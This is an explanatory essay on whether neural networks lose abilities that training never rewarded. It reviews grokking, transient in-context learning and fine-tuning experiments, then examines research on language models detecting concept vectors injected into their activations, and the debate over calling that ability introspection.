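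Because Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they could track the rule and the memorised answers separately. They tested the network's memory by removing those frequencies from the output, and its use of the rule by keeping only those frequencies. The network memorised the training pairs in the first 1,400 epochs. The rule then developed until about epoch 9,400, while performance on new pairs remained poor. Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, the memorised answers faded, the sum of the squared weights fell sharply, and accuracy on new pairs rose to nearly 100%. At these settings, a weight that had no effect on the loss would shrink to 1% of its size over those 4,600 epochs.

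With less weight decay, the network took longer to generalise, and with none it kept its memorised answers and apparently never formed the rule. Some networks also generalised when the researchers replaced weight decay with dropout, which switches off random units during training. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes a similar clean-up in networks that learn other operations from group theory, a branch of algebra. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) maps a range of settings in which too much weight decay makes training collapse.

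The memorised answers were leftovers, since they lowered the loss until the rule made them redundant. The ability to add the other 70% of pairs was a byproduct, since training never rewarded it. That ability lasted for the rest of the run because the network used the same rule for the training pairs.

### Circuit efficiency

Memorising and adding angles both give the right answers on the training pairs, so the original loss hardly distinguishes them. Varma, Shah and colleagues argue in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) that weight decay favours whichever mechanism needs smaller weights to produce equally confident answers. Memorising needs larger weights as the number of training pairs grows, while adding angles needs the same weights however many pairs there are. If, to use invented figures, memorising added one unit to the sum of squared weights for every 100 pairs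 and adding angles always added 15, adding angles would have the smaller sum once there were more than 1,500 pairs.

This account predicts that a network can also lose the rule. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all the pairs until they added perfectly, then continued training them on a small subset. When the subset was small enough, accuracy on the remaining pairs fell almost to zero, an effect they call ungrokking. As they had predicted, the change with subset size was sharp, and networks that continued training on slightly larger subsets kept the rule. The strength of the weight decay, λ, did not affect the final accuracy, which fits the theory because a larger λ increases the penalty on both mechanisms in the same proportion.

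Ungrokking shows that a byproduct can be lost even when it relies on the same mechanism as a rewarded skill. When the subset replaced the full dataset, the ability to add the missing pairs no longer served a function in training, but the rule behind it still worked for the pairs that remained. The network lost the ability anyway, because memorising had become a more efficient way to do the rewarded task.

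Varma and colleagues admit that their account is incomplete, because other researchers have observed grokking without weight decay. They suspect that gradient descent itself, like weight decay, favours efficient mechanisms. *Omnigrok* (2022) offers some support for this. It predicts that the time a network takes to generalise is inversely proportional to the weight decay, but networks with very low weight decay generalised sooner than predicted. Varma and colleagues also expect language models to have many mechanisms that vary widely in how efficient they are and how quickly they are learned, instead of one that memorises and one that generalises.

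### An ability that fades without weight decay

A capability can also disappear without weight decay. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained 12-layer transformers to label pictures of handwritten characters. Each input contained eight labelled pictures followed by an unlabelled one. Some of the eight showed the same character as the unlabelled picture, so the network could copy their label, which is a simple form of in-context learning. Each character had the same label throughout training, so the network could also memorise the labels.

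Singh and colleagues tested for in-context learning by relabelling the characters 0 or 1 at random in each input, so memorised labels were no help. Training never included such relabelling, so success on this test was a byproduct of copying labels from the context. An earlier study had stopped after 500,000 steps, when the ability was still improving. Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million steps and found that the ability peaked and then faded while the training loss continued to fall.

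Adding weight decay made in-context learning last, at least until training ended, and the memorised labels faded instead. With very strong weight decay, in-context learning faded again, but the network did not memorise the labels either. Weight decay helped when applied to the layers that probably stored the memorised labels, but not when applied only to the attention layers. The likely explanation is that in-context learning and memorisation compete for room in the network, and that weight decay weakens memorisation. Wider networks, which have more room, also lost in-context learning more slowly.

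Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, identified what replaced in-context learning in a simpler transformer with two layers. Each input held two labelled pictures and a last picture to label. The network used memory to recognise which of the two labels belonged to the last picture, then copied that label from the context rather than relying on memory alone. It did this even when the label was next to the wrong picture.

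Both strategies used the same attention heads in the second layer. The heads in the first layer initially carried information from each picture to the label after it, but later stopped doing so. When the researchers put the final second layer into copies of the network saved earlier in training, those copies still showed in-context learning at the stages when the original network had. Much of the mechanism for the lost ability had therefore survived, because the new strategy relied on it.

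The researchers also made in-context learning last by changing the data. In the original task, the matching picture in the context was a different drawing of the same character as the final picture. When the researchers made the two pictures identical, copying the label from the context became easier, and the network kept doing it. This also worked in the 12-layer transformer, so whether the ability survived depended on how well it did the rewarded task compared with its competitor.

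Neither study trained a large language model. Some of the 2023 experiments used inputs made from the token embeddings of LLaMA models, and in-context learning faded sooner with these than with pictures. But the inputs were sequences of labelled examples rather than text. A moderately uneven mix of common and rare characters, like the mix of words in ordinary language, delayed the fading. That may be one reason researchers had not seen the fading in language models.

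### Abilities that survive fine-tuning

Weight decay usually shrinks unused weights very little during fine-tuning. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and a weight decay coefficient of 0.1, for example, an unused weight keeps 99% of its size after 10,000 steps. So if an ability seems to vanish during fine-tuning, weight decay is unlikely to be the cause, and the ability may still be there.

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, trained small transformers to count letters in a string, then fine-tuned them to count the letter b. In some cases, every fine-tuning string had exactly one more b than a, so a network could succeed by counting the a's and adding one. Some networks seemed to learn roughly this small addition to their old ability, which Jain and colleagues call a wrapper. These networks stopped giving correct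 counts of a, but a probe could still read the count from their activations. Removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the old ability and made the new one worse.

Retraining also brought back the old ability to count a's. This took between 100 and 1,000 steps if the networks had practised counting b's often enough before fine-tuning, and about 3,000 if they had hardly practised counting b's. A comparison network that had started out counting b's needed 4,500 steps to learn to count a's. The difference between 3,000 and 4,500 is only modest evidence that the ability had survived. Higher learning rates during fine-tuning changed the original mechanism more.

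Jain and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned models that write children's stories to stop writing plot twists. One method reduced the share of stories with a twist to 12%, the same as in a model that had never trained on stories with twists. After 30 steps of retraining, the share was 56% in the fine-tuned model and 31% in the comparison model. Nearly all the percentages in this comparison are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests the samples were very small. But the loss also fell much faster in the fine-tuned models, and the comparison models never caught up.

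Later work has found much the same in a reasoning model. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026), researchers trained a model repeatedly on the same solutions, and further fine-tuning then seemed to destroy its reasoning. The initial results met their own criterion for a lost ability. But 20 training updates then closed 97 to 98% of the gap between it and a model that had seen each solution only once, even when the training examples were the original model's answers to general chat prompts. Without those updates, the model still could not reason well, so whether it has the capability depends on whether they count as permissible help.

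Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, tracked a hidden ability until it disappeared. They trained transformers on sequences from an artificial grammar with, for example, six ways to expand each symbol, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only three. The models soon stopped producing the other three. But when those expansions appeared earlier in a sequence, the models could still predict what came next. Fine-tuning did not reward this ability, because its sequences never contained the dropped expansions. The ability declined only after orders of magnitude more training.

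Luo and colleagues attribute the late decline to random drift. The parameters never settle completely, because each batch pushes them in a slightly different direction. After n random steps of size η, they have moved about η√n, so the time needed to drift a given distance is proportional to 1/η². By contrast, the time the models took to stop producing the deleted expansions was proportional to 1/η. Halving the learning rate η therefore doubles the time before an ability stops showing but quadruples the time before the model loses it. Weight decay made the models lose the ability sooner, while a penalty for moving away from the original parameters delayed or prevented its loss. The researchers saw a similar delay in a model that they trained on text in two languages and then fine-tuned on one, a small-scale version of the model that might still write Finnish after training on English alone.

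### Decay, interference and suppression

Researchers can distinguish these causes by experiment. If weight decay is removing a capability, reducing λ should slow the process, and setting λ to zero should stop it. If new learning is interfering, the capability can fade without any weight decay, and a wider network or different data may preserve it. If the capability is only suppressed, a little training should restore it much faster than the same training would teach it to a similar model that never had it. The comparison model is necessary because a capable model may learn a simple skill in a few steps anyway.

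Together, the experiments suggest that separate machinery without a use tends to disappear during long training if weight decay, or something with a similar effect, acts on it throughout. A byproduct of shared machinery can last as long as that machinery does, though a more efficient or more accurate way of doing the rewarded task may eventually replace the machinery. Short fine-tuning often leaves both in place, even when the model's behaviour suggests they are gone.

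Most of the evidence for this claim comes from small networks and simple tasks. Unused machinery may survive better in large language models, partly because developers usually lower the learning rate during training. In the calculation above, if the learning rate fell steadily from 3 × 10⁻⁴ to zero, about 22% of an unused weight would remain after 100,000 steps instead of 5%. But interference may be worse in models that have trained for longer. *HyperRepair* (2026) cites research suggesting that longer pre-training can make a model more sensitive to later changes in its parameters.

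There is some evidence that parts of larger models fade during pre-training. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compared copies of a billion-parameter Pythia model saved after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion training tokens. Features that responded to particular tokens or had no clear meaning tended to fade, while detectors for grammatical patterns became stronger. But the faded features may have been useful earlier in training, and the comparison does not show whether weight decay or competition removed them. A direct test would require training large models with different amounts of weight decay and tracking a capability known to be functionless across saved copies, which none of these studies did.

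## A test case: language models that detect changes to their own activations

PaLM's training corpus contained translations that had gone unnoticed, but no corpus can contain a concept injection, because an injection is not text. A model that has read a description of the technique may talk about injections fluently, but that would not help it tell a trial with an injection from a trial without one, because the prompt is the same in both. Training may still have rewarded some other skill that detection depends on.

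Injections have another advantage over most questions about a model's inner workings, which is that the researcher knows the right answer on every trial.

### How the experiment works

Lindsey first made a vector for each of 50 words. For "bread", he gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread", recorded the activations in one layer just before the answer, and subtracted the average activations for other words. In a new conversation he explained that he could inject "thoughts" into the model's mind, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On injection trials he changed the layer's activations h to

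h + αv, where v = h(bread) − average h(other words)

and α sets the strength.

Detecting an injection is more impressive than naming the injected concept. A strong enough injection of the bread vector makes a model talk about bread whatever the question, so a model that names bread may not have noticed anything. To say correctly whether an injection took place, the model has to respond to whether one did. Lindsey therefore counted a trial as a success only if the model reported an injection before it mentioned the concept, and then named the concept correctly. One model failed by answering, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Another denied an injection, used the word "amphitheaters" for no apparent reason, and changed its answer after noticing the word. Lindsey counted this as a failure too, because anyone reading the transcript could have made the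 same inference.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time when the injection was about two-thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, they never claimed to detect one, so the true rate of false alarms is probably below 3%. Injections also did not make Opus 4.1 answer yes to unrelated questions whose answer was no. To check whether the model might be claiming an injection as an excuse to talk about the concept, Lindsey invited it to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing. It still succeeded 18% of the time.

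The ability depends on the model being told about injections. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, Opus 4.1 answered yes 42% of the time with an injection and 20% without one, but only 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injected concept.

The anomaly detector that Lindsey suggests would need a standard that varies with the prompt, because normal activations do. It also seems to respond more to some disturbances than to others. Random vectors had to be much larger than concept vectors to have any effect, and even then the model reported an injection in only 9 of 100 trials.

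### The effect of the prompt

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used a stricter procedure on their Qwen model. They injected the concept only while the model processed the first exchange of the conversation and removed the vector before asking about it, so the model could detect the injection only from traces that its attention layers had stored. Instead of collecting answers, they measured the probability of "yes" as the next word. This probability rose from 0.3% to 39.9% when the prompt included a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states, with false alarms still below 1%.

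Other results make it doubtful that the model used the explanation. The document also helped when the prompt wrongly said that the researchers had changed the model's parameters. When the researchers asked more vaguely whether some concept seemed salient, meaningless filler text worked better than any real document, raising accuracy from 68% to 84% (guessing would give 50%). In a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the informative document lowered accuracy from 75% to 38%. The prompt probably affects how readily a model acts on a signal it already has, and the effect differs between models.

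Injections barely changed the Qwen model's answers to plain factual questions, but they changed its answers to confusing ones, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 26 points. Some of the effect may therefore come from the injections making the model less certain.

### Which stage of training produces the ability

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* compares models before and after post-training. The base version of Gemma 3, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters, claimed to detect an injection on 42% of trials without one and on 40 to 42% of trials with one, so it could not tell them apart. The post-trained version claimed to detect one on 38% of injection trials, averaged over 500 concepts, and on no trials without one. Post-training therefore eliminated the false alarms while barely changing how often the model reported real injections. The base models Lindsey tested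 also had many false alarms and no net success.

The post-trained model gave no false alarms in the researchers' trials, which were numbered 1 to 10. But when the prompt said "Trial 30", Gemma reliably reported an injected thought about apples, though none had been injected.

To find which training stage produced the ability, the researchers tested OLMo 3.1, whose developers publish copies of the model from each stage. The base model often reported injections when there were none. After fine-tuning on example answers, the model reported an injection 11.5 percentage points less often when there was one than when there was none. It first distinguished the two cases after direct preference optimization (DPO), when its detection rate was 9.8 points above its false alarm rate.

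DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which is preferred. For a chosen answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋, the loss is

−log σ(β[r(y₊) − r(y₋)]),

where r(y) is how much the log-probability of an answer has risen since the start of this stage, β is a constant, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss starts at 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the chosen answer by 5 and lowers that of the rejected one by 5, then with β = 0.1 the loss falls to 0.31. Ordinary fine-tuning only makes the example answers more likely, whereas DPO widens the gap between two answers.

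The researchers then trained the fine-tuned OLMo model in several ways on the same 5,000 pairs:

| Training | Detections minus false alarms (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| DPO | +14.4 |
| A different loss that also contrasts the two answers | +14.3 |
| DPO with chosen and rejected answers shuffled at random | +0.6 |
| Fine-tuning on the chosen answers | −13.5 |
| Fine-tuning on the rejected answers | −16.2 |
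| DPO with every pair reversed | −21.8 |

The model therefore needed a consistent difference between better and worse answers. Training on good answers was not enough, and neither was the form of the DPO loss. The subject of the answers mattered much less. When the researchers left out any one of eight kinds of data, such as code, mathematics or safety, the result was still between +8.3 and +14.2. Training on one kind alone gave results from +3.8 for safety data, which is barely distinguishable from zero, to +14.9 for multilingual data.

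These effects are modest. After DPO, OLMo both detected and named the concept in only 7% of injection trials, and raising β to 0.5 removed the benefit. DPO on the base Gemma model achieved at most +4.6, compared with +38.2 for Google's post-trained version. Something else in Google's post-training must account for most of Gemma's ability.

### Evidence carriers and gates

The researchers traced detection in Gemma to two groups of features, which are patterns of activity that a separate tool extracts from the network's layers. "Gates" push the model towards answering no. They are most active without an injection, and many otherwise respond to text in or just before negative answers. "Evidence carriers" lie in earlier layers, become more active as the injection gets stronger, and suppress the gates.

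Two kinds of feature are necessary because the most important gate weakens whether researchers add a concept vector or subtract it. A simple unit that applies a threshold to a weighted sum can only rise or only fall as the strength s changes. But suppose one carrier has activity max(0, s) and another max(0, −s), and the gate computes

max(0, 2 − max(0, s) − max(0, −s)).

The gate's activity is 0, 1, 2, 1 and 0 at strengths of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Random networks can produce units that respond most strongly to two dots in the same way. Gemma has hundreds of thousands of carriers, which respond to different directions.

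Interventions support this account. When the researchers held the top gates at the activity they have without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they set the gates to the values they have with an injection on trials that had none, the model reported one up to 25% of the time. Disabling the carriers roughly doubled the activity of the main gate. But no small group of carriers was essential, and the role of the attention layers remains unclear.

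Some carriers have obvious uses in reading text. One that responds to an injection of "granite" also responds to geological terms, and others respond to interjections. Training would reward features like these because they help predict words. The gate's response to injections was much weaker in the base model, so post-training seems to have developed that response.

Gemma could detect many more injections than it reported. Removing the direction in its activations that leads it to refuse requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% at a lower injection strength, though false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. Adding a single trained vector raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts not used to train it, with no false alarms. This training rewarded correct reports, so the improved ability has a training function. But the original model lacked very little, since adding one constant vector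 was enough to produce the improvement.

### Detecting something without knowing what

In small models, apparent detection can be a general tendency to say yes. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that injections into the activations of Llama 3.1 8B made it favour "yes" just as much on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater as on whether it detected an injection. The paper notes that larger models may differ.

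In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) tested two much larger open models, Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 405 billion, on 821 concepts. Among coherent answers, Qwen detected up to 54% of injections, depending on the layer, but never correctly named more than 14% of the injected concepts. Neither model gave a false alarm, but Qwen had only 30 control trials and Llama had 50.

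Qwen named the wrong concept 4,733 times, and 75% of those wrong guesses were "apple". If it had detected part of the injected concept's meaning, its mistakes should have resembled that concept. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is, and name the right concept only when the injected vector pushes them to talk about it.

Three further experiments support this. Putting the injected word in the model's earlier reply helped it name the concept more than it helped it detect the injection. Stopping the injection before Qwen began to answer hardly affected detection, but when the injection was in later layers, stopping it made Qwen mention the concept much less often. Qwen's wrong guesses came about 12 words into an answer, and its correct guesses came later, after as many as 43 words on average. It seems to have guessed "apple"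 unless the injection eventually led it to name the correct concept instead.

Other controls were less reassuring. At many layers, Qwen's answers attributed an injection to another model as often as to itself. Even at a layer where this did not happen, 29% of the time it answered that it felt as though it had hands. Lederman and Mahowald still found more detection at that layer than these false answers could explain. Qwen therefore has a real but narrow ability to detect injections, but it also makes many false reports.

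The Qwen model of Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did better at picking the injected concept from a list of nine. Under the best prompt, "programming" was identified correctly in intermediate layers almost every time, but "cats" and "bread" never were. The researchers accept that this shows only that information about the concept persists in the network, not that the model recognises it as injected.

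### The dispute over "introspection"

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the usual experiment cannot distinguish sensitivity to injections from sensitivity to anything unusual, because the injection is the only unusual thing in it. They added trials with no injection in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern, but they also labelled many of the added trials as injections.

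That is not clearly a mistake, since the instruction does make the concept more active inside the model, and "injection" was the closest answer available. But Llama, Qwen and Gemma also failed when Singh and colleagues offered a third answer for manipulation through the prompt. Llama mostly chose "injection" and Qwen mostly chose "no intervention". The researchers could not test the Claude models that Lindsey used. They think training could probably teach models to distinguish injection from manipulation through the prompt.

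Part of the disagreement is about what "introspection" means. Lindsey requires a report to be accurate, to depend causally on the internal state it describes, and not to rely on the model's own earlier words. He also requires the model to represent the state *as* its own, for which he claims only indirect evidence. Siyuan Song and colleagues proposed in 2025 that introspection must be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation. Singh and colleagues, like Lindsey, require the model to represent the state as its own. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. Such a rule could be perfectly accurate without monitoring anything in their sense.

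Lederman and Mahowald call the ability introspection. They compare it to an influential 1977 account by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, which they read as saying that people can detect an anomaly in their own thinking and then make up an explanation for it. Both sides could accept that the models have a general sense of irregularity.

The ability does not extend to every internal state that affects behaviour. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) reports that injected "pain" states changed a model's behaviour and remained readable from its activations. Training could teach the model to name these states without error, but without that training it reported them no more often than in matched controls, except in one case where the rate was 2.2 percentage points higher.

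### Predicting one's own behaviour

Some evidence for introspection concerns what a model would do, not what is happening inside it. In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues fine-tuned models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. A model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of the first model's behaviour. The researchers took this as evidence that a model has privileged access to itself.

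Song and colleagues replied that models generally predict similar models better, and that every model is most similar to itself. They found no further advantage when models predicted themselves. Singh and colleagues add that a model could succeed by simulating its answer to the question, without representing its own states. Lindsey prefers to call this self-modelling. Self-prediction is in any case a poor test of functionless capabilities, because the fine-tuning rewarded the models for it.

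In a more relevant study, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to make risky choices. The models then described themselves as risk-seeking, although the training had rewarded only the choices. The self-description looks like a byproduct, but it may be closer to naming a concept than to detecting an injection. If fine-tuning makes ideas about risk more active throughout the network, the model may use the word "risk" without examining anything about itself.

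### How the three views fare

None of the three views predicted that preference training would produce detection and ordinary fine-tuning would not.

The view that training builds only what lowers the loss led people to expect no such ability, because introspection has no obvious use in training. The results are consistent with that view if a general sense of irregularity helps a model predict text. The base models' failure counts against this explanation, though they may detect irregularities without using them to answer the question. Preference training could reward the same sense more strongly, since a model has to tell a better answer from a worse one. That would explain why the contrast between answers mattered more than their subject, but the explanation was proposed after the results were known.

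Singh and colleagues' objection supports this view, because a mechanism that responds to strange prompts as well as injections might have been useful in training, while one that responded only to injections could not have been. Lindsey also found a related ability with a plausible use. When he inserted a random word into Claude's response and asked whether it had meant to say it, Claude usually called the word an accident. Claude more often accepted the word as intended if he had injected the matching concept beforehand. Checking words against earlier intentions could help a model resist users who write part of its answer for it. However, this ability depended on a different layer, just over halfway through the network, so its usefulness does not show that the mechanism for detecting injections is also useful.

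People who expect byproducts predicted the general form of the result better, because they expect an unrewarded ability to rely on machinery that training built for other reasons and to vary between models. The evidence carriers seem to be largely ordinary features for reading text, and the gates are connected with saying no. Qwen2.5 72B, one of the models Singh and colleagues tested, almost never reported an injection. But people who call the ability a byproduct also have to identify the rewarded skill it came from. The best candidate is a habit of denying strange experiences, which an injection disrupts. Training on preferences about either mathematics or multilingual text was enough to produce some ability to distinguish trials with an injection from trials without one, and it is not clear why either would teach that habit.

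Sceptics would have expected the corrections, namely the bias towards "yes" in a small model, the guesses of "apple" and the confusion between prompts and injections. They cannot explain away the finding that larger models give different answers to identical prompts depending on whether there has been an injection, while mostly answering unrelated questions as before. Llama 3.1, at least, could not have learned the procedure from descriptions of Lindsey's experiment, because it came out in 2024, before he published it. The sceptics' remaining position is that the capability is cruder than the word "introspection" suggests.

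The byproduct view currently best explains the narrow capability of reporting injections, but it is still unclear whether the broader capability of detecting anomalies serves a function in training.

### Separating a byproduct from a hidden use

Disabling the gates and measuring the loss would be a poor removal test, because the gates also help the model say no to other questions. A better experiment would prevent detection from developing in the first place. Let A be the preference loss, and let B be a loss that is low when the model reports injections correctly. Whenever a training step would improve detection, that is, whenever ∇A·∇B is positive, the experimenter would replace ∇A with

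∇A − (∇A·∇B / |∇B|²) ∇B.

This removes the part of the step that lowers B, as Kitkana and Arora did for digit recognition. OLMo suits the experiment because its preference data are public and 5,000 pairs are enough to produce the ability.

If the model reached the same preference loss without learning to detect injections, detection would be a byproduct of this stage. A higher loss would suggest a hidden use, but blocking detection might also have blocked something else, such as learning to answer no to odd questions in general. A second run could check this by blocking improvement on those questions instead. A hidden use would be likely only if blocking detection raised the loss more than this second run did.

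The experimenter should also test whether each model notices ordinary anomalies, such as a sentence copied into the middle of an unrelated document. If a model lost the ability to detect injections but still noticed these anomalies, and its loss didn't rise, then detecting injections would be a separate ability that doesn't help lower the loss, whether or not noticing odd text does. If both abilities disappeared together and the loss rose, the detector would probably have a use in training. Reporting an injection would then be an old skill applied to a new kind of input, like doubling in the toy network.
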